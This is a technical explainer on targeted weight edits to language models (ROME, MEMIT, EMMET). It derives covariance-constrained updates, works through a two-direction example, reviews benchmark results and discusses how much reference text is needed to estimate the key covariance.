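# Preserving unrelated model behaviour during targeted weight edits: covariance constraints and what they protect

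## What a weight edit changes and what it should leave alone

A weight edit is a small, deliberate change to the numbers inside a trained language model, made to alter specific answers. Language models learn facts during training, for example that Michael Jordan played basketball or that Polaris lies in Ursa Minor, but some of what they learn is wrong or goes out of date. Retraining a large model to repair a handful of answers is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compute the repair directly, by finding the matrices that matter most for the answer and adding a correction to them. The model also uses those matrices to answer other questions, write code and refuse harmful requests, so a correction that fixes one answer can spoil any of these.

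### The matrix that editors change

Nearly all research on weight editing concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called its hidden state. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, then a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each vector separately and adds the result to it. The feed-forward blocks contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

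Inside the block are two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them. Leaving out a normalisation step, the computation on a hidden state h is

k = σ(W_in h), then m = W k.

The first matrix, W_in, expands the hidden state. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives four as the typical factor. The second matrix, W, brings the result back to the original length, and the block then adds m to the hidden state. The kind of editor discussed here changes W but not W_in. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of the early work, h has 1,600 entries and k has 6,400. One such W therefore holds a little over ten million numbers, less than one percent of the model.

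### A matrix as a memory

Why would anyone expect to find a fact in W? The idea comes from two papers of 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, showed how to store pairs of vectors in a single matrix. Call the first vector of each pair the key k and the second the value v. To store a pair, add the product v k^T to the matrix; to look it up, multiply the matrix by the key. With several pairs in store the matrix is

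W = v₁k₁^T + v₂k₂^T + v₃k₃^T + …

and multiplying by k₁ gives v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) and so on. If the keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other, every term except the first vanishes and the lookup returns exactly v₁. If k₂ overlaps k₁, some of v₂ comes back as well. Kohonen called this crosstalk. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached much the same construction from a model of groups of neurons, and chose the word "interactive" because the stored traces interact in storage. The arithmetic has not aged. *TANSAR* (2026) builds a new memory for language models on the same sum, and there too each stored item adds to a lookup in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query.

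A matrix with N columns can hold at most N mutually orthogonal keys. With more keys, one can still choose the W that minimizes the total squared error, the sum of ‖v − W k‖² over all pairs. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, turned this old observation into an editing method. They treated one layer of an image generator as such a memory and overwrote a single entry with as little damage to the rest as they could. In one edit, they made a model of church scenes draw trees growing out of the towers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the method to language models and called it ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It does not depend on the transformer, since W can be any linear map, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports trying it on several matrices of Mamba, a language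 model with a different architecture.

The linear-memory view, in which the whole vector of activations is one key, is a modelling assumption that Meng and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis. Geva and colleagues had described the same block differently, treating each hidden neuron as a separate memory. In their account, a neuron's row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text, its column of the second matrix is the value, and a typical input activates hundreds of these memories at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, a follow-up method designed for thousands of edits at a time. MEMIT's derivation starts by assuming that pretraining left W at the least-squares optimum for some set of stored pairs, although pretraining had no such target and adjusted all the weights together to predict the next token.

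W is a linear map, so the points above about overlapping keys hold exactly for its output. Two other parts of this view are doubtful. One is that a fact corresponds to one key and one value at one place in the network. The other is that the model's other behaviour is preserved as long as W returns roughly the old values for a sample of old keys.

### One edit, step by step

MEMIT's running example is an edit that makes a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Editing methods represent a fact as a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an object (basketball), and the edit replaces the object. ROME and MEMIT make this edit in the same four steps, with small differences.

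Meng and colleagues developed a test called causal tracing to find which layer to edit. They ran a factual prompt normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the right answer. They then repeated the noisy run with a single hidden state restored to its clean value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks around that site accounted for much more of the effect than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6). ROME therefore edits one feed-forward block in the middle of the network, while MEMIT edits a range of them (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J).

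ROME passes text ending in "Michael Jordan" through the model and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. That vector varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings and uses the result as the new edit's key, k₁.

The editor searches for v₁, the vector that W should return for k₁. It treats W's output at that position as a free vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, with all weights frozen, until the model completes the prompt with "baseball". ROME adds a penalty that keeps the model's continuations of "Michael Jordan is a" close to what they were. MEMIT searches for a change to the hidden state at the last of its edited layers, and on GPT-J it caps the norm of that change at three quarters of the hidden state's norm.

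Before the edit, the matrix W returns W k₁ for the key k₁, and the residual is the gap v₁ − W k₁. For a batch of edits, the keys and values become the columns of K1 and V1, so the residual is R = V1 − W K1. The editor needs a change Δ such that Δ K1 equals R or comes close. ROME requires equality for its single edit. MEMIT allows a small squared error across the batch and spreads the residual over the layers it edits, recomputing the keys after changing each one.

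The last step has many possible solutions. For one edit in GPT-2 XL, there are 1,600 equations and ten million unknowns, so countless Δ would produce "baseball", but they would affect the model's other outputs differently. ROME and MEMIT both choose among them using the key covariance, a record of which input directions ordinary text uses and how strongly.

### Why other answers move

After the edit the matrix returns (W + Δ)k = W k + Δk for every key k, whatever text it came from. Take the simplest Δ that does the job for Jordan, which is r k₁^T / (k₁·k₁), where r is the residual. The output for another key k then shifts by

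Δk = r × (k·k₁)/(k₁·k₁).

If that last ratio is 0.4 for the name Kobe Bryant, the edit shifts Bryant's output by 40 percent of the shift that changed Jordan's sport to baseball. A token in the middle of a Python program might have a ratio of 0.02 and shift by 2 percent. The output stays the same only for keys at right angles to Jordan's. Whether a shift matters depends on the later layers, which are nonlinear. A small shift may leave the model's top choice of word unchanged, or it may change it if two words were nearly tied.

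A different update can leave the output for Bryant unchanged. If we replace k₁^T/(k₁·k₁) with any row vector u^T for which u·k₁ = 1, the shift becomes r(u·k), which is zero for Bryant if u is orthogonal to Bryant's key. Such a u exists unless the two keys are parallel. But no edit can protect every key this way. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, so once the keys to protect include 6,400 linearly independent ones, the only Δ that leaves all their outputs unchanged is zero. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that in practice editors sample many more keys than that. When the sampled keys include 6,400 independent ones, an exact edit always changes the outputs for some of them, and the editor can only choose which ones and by how much.

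Some editors avoid the problem by leaving W unchanged and storing the new facts elsewhere. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters, while other systems look up the new fact and put it in the prompt. This avoids interference in the original weights, but storage keeps growing, answering takes extra computation, and the model no longer works without its store (*ManiEdit*, 2026). The system also has to decide which questions to send to the store, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) counts as a further overhead. Old entries accumulate unless somebody retires them, a problem that *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) raises for several of these methods.

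### What should change and what should not

The Jordan edit divides the model's behaviour into three groups. Answers to paraphrases of the edited question should change, so when asked what sport Jordan plays professionally, the model should answer baseball. Answers about similar subjects should not change, so the model should still say that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball. General abilities, such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, should also stay as they were.

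The procedure affects these groups differently. Paraphrases tend to follow the edit because the key is computed at the subject's name. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at "Jordan" cannot depend on the words after it, so "Michael Jordan plays" and "Michael Jordan was born in" produce the same key and get the same new value. The shared key also puts other facts about Jordan at risk, which is presumably why ROME needs its penalty on "Michael Jordan is a". The MEMIT paper notes that reversed statements, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", need separate edits. Meng and colleagues expect an edit to leak most to similar subjects. General abilities involve far more keys than any list of neighbours could cover.

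Four measures have become standard:

- Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in editing.
- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar but unedited subjects that the model still answers correctly.
- Fluency is the variety of the generated text, computed from the entropy of its two- and three-word sequences; it drops if the model starts writing "baseball baseball baseball".

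High efficacy does not show that an edit left unrelated behaviour alone. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a single layer of GPT-J to insert one false fact at a time, efficacy was 100 percent and generalization 96.6 percent, but specificity fell from 83.0 percent to 10.3 percent.

That result comes from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false statement to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. It includes paraphrases (some with an irrelevant sentence in front), openings for free text about Snow, and ten prompts about other linebackers, for whom the answer should stay "linebacker". An edit succeeds if "goaltender" becomes more likely than "linebacker", even if the model would write some third word.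 A neighbouring prompt passes if "linebacker" is still more likely than "goaltender".

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) made ZsRE, the other common dataset, to train systems that extract facts from text. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, they had crowd workers phrase each relation as questions. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) used the dataset for editing because it already contained human paraphrases. On ZsRE, the model's top answer has to match the target. In the ROME and MEMIT papers, the specificity prompt is an unrelated fact drawn at random, which Meng and colleagues themselves found to be an insensitive test of damage. *MetaKE* (2026) still uses both datasets.

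Papers compute specificity on ZsRE in two ways. The MEMIT paper counts correct answers, and unedited GPT-J gets only 27.0 percent of them right. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) counts answers that match the model's answers before the edit, right or wrong, so an unedited model would score 100 percent by construction. For GPT-J, a score of 26 percent therefore means nearly perfect preservation under the MEMIT definition but severe damage under the other.

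None of the four measures covers general abilities. Fluency comes closest, but a model can still write varied, grammatical text after losing the ability to do arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to test such skills separately, as *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) does with mathematical reasoning problems.

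## Computing an update that disturbs stored memories least

Once the search for a target value has produced a key and a residual, infinitely many matrices Δ would map the key to the residual. ROME and MEMIT choose the Δ that changes the layer's output least, on average, over ordinary text. This criterion determines a unique Δ, and the formula for it needs only the key covariance C, not the training data.

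### Expected disturbance

The rule comes from work on image generators. Bau and colleagues built a tool that let a user copy a helmet from a rider, paste it onto a horse's head, and mark a few other horses to show how widely the change should apply. The edited model then drew hats on horses in many poses and settings, although its training pictures contained no horse with a hat. Training all the weights on the pasted example did not work, because a generator has enough parameters to fit the example without learning to generalize from it. Bau and colleagues therefore changed only one layer and measured the damage at that layer's output instead of in the finished picture.

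The expected disturbance is the average squared length of the shift Δk over reference text:

E‖Δk‖² = trace(Δ C Δ^T), where C = E[k k^T].

C has one row and one column for each entry of the key, so in GPT-2 XL it is a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix. An editor computes C once per layer and can then calculate the expected disturbance from any proposed Δ without running the model again.

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular input directions u₁, u₂, …, and the eigenvalue σᵢ is the average squared size of the reference keys along uᵢ. The expected disturbance is the sum of σᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖². Changing how W responds to a direction therefore adds a lot to the disturbance if the reference keys are typically large along that direction, and almost nothing if they are typically close to zero along it.

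C is an uncentred covariance, computed without subtracting the mean key μ. Subtracting μ would hide part of the damage, because an update that shifts every output by the same vector Δμ would then appear harmless.

### From the normal equation to MEMIT

MEMIT's derivation treats W as a memory that already holds some old pairs, with keys K0 and values V0, at the smallest possible total squared error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives a condition on W known as the normal equation:

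W K0K0^T = V0K0^T.

The edited matrix W + Δ should store the old pairs and the new ones together, so it should minimise

‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K1 − V1‖².

This is again a least-squares problem, and its normal equation is

(W + Δ)(K0K0^T + K1K1^T) = V0K0^T + V1K1^T.

Subtracting the original normal equation removes W K0K0^T on the left and V0K0^T on the right. Moving W K1K1^T across leaves

Δ(K0K0^T + K1K1^T) = (V1 − W K1)K1^T = R K1^T.

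Nobody can list the pairs that a model stored during training, so a formula that needed K0 and V0 would be useless. But V0 has dropped out, and K0 survives only in the product K0K0^T. That product is the sum of k k^T over the stored keys, or in other words the number of stored keys times their average k k^T. Meng and colleagues assume that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs. They estimate the average by running text through the model (they used Wikipedia) and replace the unknown count with an adjustable number λ. The result is MEMIT's update:

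Δ = R K1^T (λC + K1K1^T)^-1.

The formula for Δ does not need the assumption that pretraining left W at a least-squares optimum, which looks like the weakest step in the derivation. Gupta and colleagues instead aim to keep the outputs for old keys at W K0, whatever those outputs are. They minimise λ trace(ΔCΔ^T) + ‖ΔK1 − R‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives the same Δ. The two approaches agree because expanding ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖² gives the old error, plus ‖ΔK0‖², plus a cross term that vanishes for every Δ if W satisfies the normal equation. If W does not satisfy it, the original objective also favours changes that repair old errors, while the objective of Gupta and colleagues only penalises change, which is the better goal for preserving unrelated behaviour.

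The formula remains in use. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to insert long passages, such as proofs and code, by splitting the text into segments and giving each segment its own key and value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) applies it unchanged to models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right.

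### Requiring an exact fit

ROME minimises the expected disturbance among the matrices that fit its single edit exactly, so that Δk = r. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles such problems, and here it gives the condition ΔC = Λk^T for some vector Λ. Multiplying by C^-1 gives Δ = Λ(C^-1k)^T, and the requirement Δk = r then fixes Λ. The update is

Δ = r (C^-1k)^T / (k^T C^-1 k).

If C were a multiple of the identity, this would reduce to r k^T/(k·k), the simplest update for the Jordan edit. In general, C^-1 turns the update away from directions in which keys from text are often large.

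Bau and colleagues had already found the direction C^-1k and noticed that it depends on the key but not on the new value. They could not compute Λ directly because layers in their generators apply nonlinear steps after the matrix, so they fixed the direction and searched for Λ by gradient descent. No nonlinear step follows W in a transformer's feed-forward block, so Meng and colleagues could compute Λ directly. A ROME edit on GPT-2 XL took about two seconds, including the search for the value.

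The number s = k^T C^-1 k measures how unusual a key is relative to those in the reference text. ROME's expected disturbance is ‖r‖²/s, so an edit causes less disturbance when its key points in directions that are rare in that text than when it resembles the keys of ordinary text.

### An example with two directions

Suppose keys have two entries and the output is a single number. Keys from the reference text lie mostly along the first direction, with C = diag(100, 1). The edit has key k = (1, 1) and residual r = 1, so any Δ whose entries sum to 1 fits exactly.

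| Update | Δ | Share of the edit achieved | Expected disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest exact update | (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 25.25 |
| ROME | (0.0099, 0.9901) | 100% | 0.990 |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.1 | (0.0090, 0.9009) | 91% | 0.82 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.0050, 0.4975) | 50% | 0.25 |

The smallest exact update splits the change evenly between the two directions, and nearly all of its disturbance comes from the first (100 × 0.5² = 25). ROME puts 99 percent of the change into the second direction, which cuts the disturbance by a factor of 25. Its Δ is longer than the smallest one (0.99 against 0.71), so the size of a weight change doesn't reliably indicate how much it disturbs stored memories.

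That saving is an average over the reference text, and some inputs do worse. For a typical key in the heavily used direction, (10, 0), the output shifts by 5 under the smallest update and by 0.1 under ROME. For a key in the lightly used direction, (0, 1), it shifts by 0.5 under the smallest update and by 0.99 under ROME. If the second direction belonged to a skill that the reference text rarely uses, using C would make the edit disturb that skill more.

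For a single edit, MEMIT's update points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter. It achieves a share s/(λ + s) of the edit at a disturbance of s/(λ + s)² (for r = 1). Here s = 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, so λ = 1 achieves about half of the edit at about a quarter of ROME's disturbance. Disturbance grows with the square of the share, so the last few percent of an edit add the most. Half an edit may be enough, since the model only has to assign a higher probability to "baseball" than to "basketball".

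The same algebra shows which keys an edit disturbs. Under ROME, the output for another key k′ shifts by r times (k^T C^-1 k′)/s. Bau and colleagues describe this as measuring overlap after "whitening", or rescaling the input directions until the reference text uses all of them equally. In the whitened space, ROME's update is the smallest that makes the edit. Overlap measured without whitening can be misleading. In the example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet ROME's edit of (1, 1) moves the output for (1, −1) by −0.98, almost the full size of the edit in the opposite direction.

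Tian and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for edits made together in one batch. The interference with one segment is at most the sum, over the other segments, of the size of each change times |k^T A k′|, where A is the inverse of the key statistics. They then treat |k^T A k′| as proportional to cosine similarity, and defend their way of splitting text by showing that it produces keys with lower cosine similarity. The two are proportional only if A weights all directions equally, and the covariance is used to weight them differently.

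### Exact fits for a batch

Gupta and colleagues extended ROME to many edits at once and called the method EMMET. The derivation is the same, with one multiplier vector per edit, and the solution is

Δ = R (K1^T C^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T C^-1.

With one edit, this is ROME's formula. With several, the matrix K1^T C^-1 K1 has one row and column per edit, and it is invertible only if the edited keys are linearly independent. Two edits about the same person have nearly the same key, so a batch can easily come close to violating this condition. Gupta and colleagues saw no outright failures, but the matrix was often ill-conditioned, meaning tiny rounding errors could grow into large errors in Δ. They fixed this by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry.

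In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, an exact fit scored almost the same as MEMIT's approximate one on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, with up to 10,000 edits in a batch. After batches of 256 edits to Llama-2-7B, the two methods also degraded the model to a similar degree on four language-understanding tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. Gupta and colleagues had expected the exact fit to do less damage, because they thought the loose fit might be degrading edited models. They suggest that exactness brings no benefit because the key is itself an approximation, averaged over several contexts.

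Another, simpler explanation is that adding 0.1 to the diagonal turns EMMET into MEMIT with a particular λ, so the fit is no longer exact. MEMIT's formula can be written as R(λI + K1^T C^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T C^-1, which differs from EMMET's only in having λ on the diagonal. The added 0.1 would also explain why EMMET needs a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak score. If that weight multiplies C in both methods, EMMET at a weight of 10,000 computes the same update as MEMIT at 1,000. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about truly exact batch edits.

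Single edits allow a cleaner comparison of ROME and MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues used each method to edit one layer for 1,000 CounterFact facts, one fact at a time, with a corrected implementation of ROME. On GPT-J the results were nearly identical (specificity was 81.9 percent for ROME and 82.1 percent for MEMIT). On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT had lower generalization than ROME (91.7 percent against 96.7) and higher specificity (82.8 percent against 80.8), as one would expect from an edit that falls slightly short of its target.

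### Choosing λ

Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. These values are much larger than the 0.1 and 1 of the two-direction example because the average s grows with the length of the keys. For a key drawn at random from the reference text, the average of s is trace(C^-1C), which equals the number of entries in the key, or 16,384 for GPT-J. With λ = 15,000, a single edit whose key had this average s would achieve 16,384/(15,000 + 16,384), or 52 percent, of the residual at one layer. Keys at the end of a person's name may well have a larger s than average, and the near-identical results of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J suggest that λ did not weaken the edits there enough to matter much.

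λ can also be read as a count of old memories. Since λC stands in for K0K0^T, setting λ to 15,000 weights the old memories as if there were 15,000 of them, each with a typical key. One new edit adds a single key to be weighed against the old ones, and a batch of 10,000 adds 10,000. The same λ therefore protects old behaviour less strongly as the batch grows, so a value tuned on one batch size may not suit another.

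In MEMIT's ablation, specificity and fluency rose steadily as λ increased, while efficacy and generalization fell. The overall score, the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, peaked at a λ of around 10,000. This is the best evidence in the MEMIT paper that the covariance term has the effect expected from the derivation, because the runs differ only in that term's weight, λ. The score doesn't include general abilities, though, so the peak marks the best compromise between changing the edited facts and leaving neighbouring facts unchanged. Someone who cared more about general abilities might prefer a larger λ, but the ablation doesn't show how much larger it should be.

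### Spreading the edit and capping its size

MEMIT divides an edit among several layers, starting with the lowest. On GPT-J, the first of the six layers receives a sixth of the change needed in the hidden state as its residual, and MEMIT solves for Δ there using that layer's own C. It then recomputes the keys and the remaining change before editing each subsequent layer. The second layer receives a fifth of the remaining change, the third a quarter, and so on until the last layer receives all of it.

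When an edit is spread across layers, later layers can make up for earlier shortfalls. Suppose the penalty lets each layer achieve only half of the residual it receives, and changes pass up to the last layer unaltered. A single layer would then deliver 50 percent of the edit, whereas six layers would deliver about 77 percent. Spreading also makes each update smaller. Meng and colleagues give this as their motive, citing earlier evidence that edits are more robust when the weights change less. In their ablation on GPT-J, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity.

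Gupta and colleagues separated the spreading of edits across layers from the formula for Δ and found that spreading matters mainly for large batches. When editing a single layer, MEMIT handled batches of up to 1,024 edits on GPT-2 XL, 256 on Llama-2-7B and 4,096 on GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, spreading helped on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not on Llama-2-7B.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that MEMIT should not divide the change equally among layers. On 200 CounterFact facts, they replaced one layer's output with the value that MEMIT's sharing rule would assign to it and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The rise was close to 1.0 at the last layer but below 0.1 at the first in all three of their models. When they computed a separate target for each layer instead, the rise was close to 1.0 at every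 layer. This test is somewhat unfair to MEMIT, since a fifth or a sixth of a change is not supposed to produce the answer alone. Their theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and they acknowledge that the error does not necessarily grow when the bound does.

Stronger evidence comes from their alternative, BLUE, which edits only the first and last of the chosen layers and computes a target for each directly. Across 12 experiments that applied batches of edits one after another, adding BLUE to four existing methods improved their performance by 35.59 percent on average, and the edited models also kept more of their general capabilities. MEMIT's gain from spreading the update across layers seems to depend less on using many layers than on giving each one a sensible target.

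MEMIT caps the change to the hidden state at three quarters of the state's own length on GPT-J and three tenths on GPT-NeoX. Because the update is proportional to the residual, its expected disturbance grows with the square of the residual. The cap therefore guards against the occasional fact for which gradient descent would produce a very large change. The cap does not depend on C and applies to each edit separately. Park and Jo still use the three-quarters limit for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5.

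### Results of the original experiments

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, restoring the model after each edit. ROME reached 100 percent efficacy and 96.4 percent generalization, while specificity fell from 78.1 percent to 75.4. On GPT-J, fine-tuning with a limit on how far any single weight could move had almost the same specificity as ROME (78.6 percent against 78.9) but less than half the generalization (47.9 against 99.1). The limit protected neighbouring facts about as well as the covariance did, but only by producing edits that often failed to carry over to rephrased prompts. Some of ROME's advantage may come from its choice of key and value, which it fits over varied openings, rather than from the covariance C.

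Inserting a single fact is easier than inserting many. In 2022, Meng and colleagues compared MEMIT with ROME and fine-tuning by inserting 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. The fine-tuning used weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. MEMIT and fine-tuning inserted the facts as one batch, while ROME inserted them one after another.

| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
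|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |

MEMIT lowered GPT-J's specificity by about ten points and barely reduced its fluency. Fine-tuning taught the model the new facts equally well, but the model then failed on more than half of the neighbouring prompts, and its text became highly repetitive, with a fluency score of 293.9. On GPT-NeoX, MEMIT lowered specificity by a similar amount, from 81.6 percent to 70.8, and fluency fell from 620.4 to 606.4, a larger drop than on GPT-J.

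These results were striking at a time when other editors had handled at most a few dozen facts, but the table is not a controlled test of the covariance constraint. The fine-tuning baseline changed only layer 21, while MEMIT changed layers 3 to 8, and the two methods had different training objectives. ROME's collapse is stronger evidence of a problem with making edits in sequence than of a problem with exact fits. Its formula uses the same C every time and includes nothing to protect earlier edits, and its scores were already falling at 32 edits. EMMET, which applies nearly the same formula to a single batch of edits, performs about as well as MEMIT.

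Meng and colleagues inserted 300 facts for each of 27 relations and found some relations harder to edit than others. Every method they tested had trouble with the sport an athlete plays, the relation in the Jordan example, where MEMIT traded generalization against specificity. Athletes' names may have similar keys, in which case no choice of Δ could change one athlete's sport without substantially disturbing what the model stores about others.

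### What the derivation assumes

The formula does not need W to be an optimal store of old pairs, but three other assumptions carry more weight.

The formula for Δ takes the new keys and values as given. It maps the keys in K1 to the values in V1 while disturbing stored memories as little as possible, but it does not check whether V1 will produce the right answer in use. Park and Jo found that in LLaDA, one of their masked diffusion models, edits with one-word answers usually worked, but those with four-token answers succeeded only 39 percent of the time. The editor had optimised the value with the whole answer masked, but during generation the model also passes through states in which some of the words are already filled in. Including these states when optimising the value raised the success rate to 73 percent, with the formula for Δ unchanged.

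The sampled keys also have to represent the behaviour the edit should preserve. A skill that rarely appears in the reference text gets little protection, however much users value it, just like the lightly used direction in the example.

Finally, the derivation measures harm as squared error at the output of one layer. This treats a shift of a given length as equally bad in every output direction, although later layers may be insensitive to some directions and amplify others. For exact edits, giving the output directions different fixed weights would leave the ROME and EMMET formulas unchanged, because the constraint already fixes the output for the edited key. The weights would matter if they varied with the input, for instance if a shift were harmless in a sports article but very damaging in a line of code, and C doesn't capture that variation.

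A one-layer measure also misses the combined effect of several updates. If six layers each shift the output for some unrelated key by a sixth of the original amount, the squared error at each layer falls to a thirty-sixth, and the sum over the layers to a sixth. But all six shifts add into the same hidden state, and if they point the same way, the total shift is as large as before. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports a side effect of MEMIT that accumulates across layers in this way. Editing made the model's most confident answers less reliable, and a dispersion ratio that tracks the effect fell from 1 in the unedited model to 0.62. Applying the saved update for any one of the five edited layers alone left the ratio between 0.97 and 1.03, and removing any one from the full set raised it only to between 0.79 and 0.85. The five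 separate effects added up to about 0.03, against 0.38 for the complete edit, so checking each layer separately would have missed almost all of the effect.

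## Choosing the reference text and how much of it to use

The key covariance C is the only term in the ROME and MEMIT formulas that contains information about the rest of the model's behaviour, so the reference text used to estimate C determines which behaviour an edit preserves. Meng and colleagues took their text from Wikipedia, and most later researchers have done the same. Recent experiments suggest that Wikipedia is a poor choice for models used for mathematics or code.

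### From text to a stored matrix

To estimate C, an editor passes text through the unedited model and collects the key k that enters W at every token. It averages k k^T over all tokens and stores the result for later edits. Each edited layer needs its own C. For ROME, Meng and colleagues used random articles from a May 2020 Wikipedia snapshot, cutting each off at the model's maximum input length. They kept the keys of all tokens, not just names, so C mostly describes commas, verbs and words like "the", even though ROME makes its edits at the last token of a name.

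In Llama-3-8B a key has 14,336 entries, so C has 14,336², or about 206 million, which is three and a half times as many as the matrix W it protects. Stored as 32-bit numbers, C takes about 820 MB per layer. Keeping a running total avoids storing each token's key separately, which would take about 2.5 terabytes per layer for 44 million tokens.

Papers often give the amount of reference text in "samples", which can mean very different things. The ROME paper describes collecting 100,000 keys. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues report 100,000 samples of Wikitext for GPT-J and 50,000 for GPT-NeoX, but Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, count about 44 million keys per layer. These figures would be consistent if a sample were an article. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, used 100,000 Wikipedia articles as their baseline, which came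 to about 54.8 million tokens.

### How many keys an estimate needs

Each product k k^T covers a single direction. With fewer independent keys than dimensions, some direction u is at right angles to all of them, so Cu = 0 and C doesn't have the inverse that ROME's formula uses. MEMIT inverts λC + K1K1^T instead, where the edited keys can supply a few missing directions. A single edit supplies at most one, so using MEMIT to make one edit to Llama-3-8B, whose keys have 14,336 dimensions, takes at least 14,335 independent reference keys.

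At exactly this minimum, the formula gives a useless update. The edited key k is then the only key with a component along u, and the best update is Δ = r u^T/(u·k). This update makes the edit exactly and leaves every output on the reference keys unchanged. But u·k may be tiny, which makes Δ very large. A prompt whose key differs slightly from k along u then produces a badly wrong output.

Gupta and colleagues saw something like this in GPT-2 XL when they used about as many reference keys as dimensions. For single edits with EMMET, the batch version of ROME, efficacy fell from 99.9 percent to 50.4, generalization from 94.0 to 50.4, and specificity from 65.6 to 49.1. Random guessing between CounterFact's two answers would score about 50 percent on all three, so the edits had apparently broken the model.

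If the sample is only somewhat larger than the minimum, the covariance matrix can be inverted but is still inaccurate in the weak directions. Suppose the keys are independent and normally distributed, with m keys per dimension. By random-matrix theory, the most underestimated direction is then estimated at only (1 − 1/√m)² of its true strength, which is zero for m = 1, 9 percent for m = 2 and 47 percent for m = 10. Keys from neighbouring words resemble each other, so real text should need more keys for the same accuracy.

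Gupta and colleagues found that two keys per dimension, or about 32,000 tokens for GPT-J, were enough for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to match their CounterFact results with the full 44 million. Llama-2-7B needed about ten per dimension, and with smaller samples and batches of up to ten edits, the matrix sometimes had no inverse until they added a small regularisation term. They recommend ten keys per dimension, or about 143,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B. The original procedure took 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama-2-7B, while the reduced one takes minutes.

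This advice comes from tests of batches of up to 1,024 edits, measured on efficacy, generalization and specificity. Gupta and colleagues did not test general abilities or sequential edits. A sample of 143,000 tokens might represent the keys of names well but contain too little code to protect the model's programming ability.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) needed even less text in *CrispEdit*, but for a different kind of constraint. Their method fine-tunes the model while blocking weight changes that would strongly affect its loss on reference text. They made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and varied the number of Wikipedia samples. GSM8K consists of math word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

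| Wikipedia samples | Edited questions answered correctly (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.3 |

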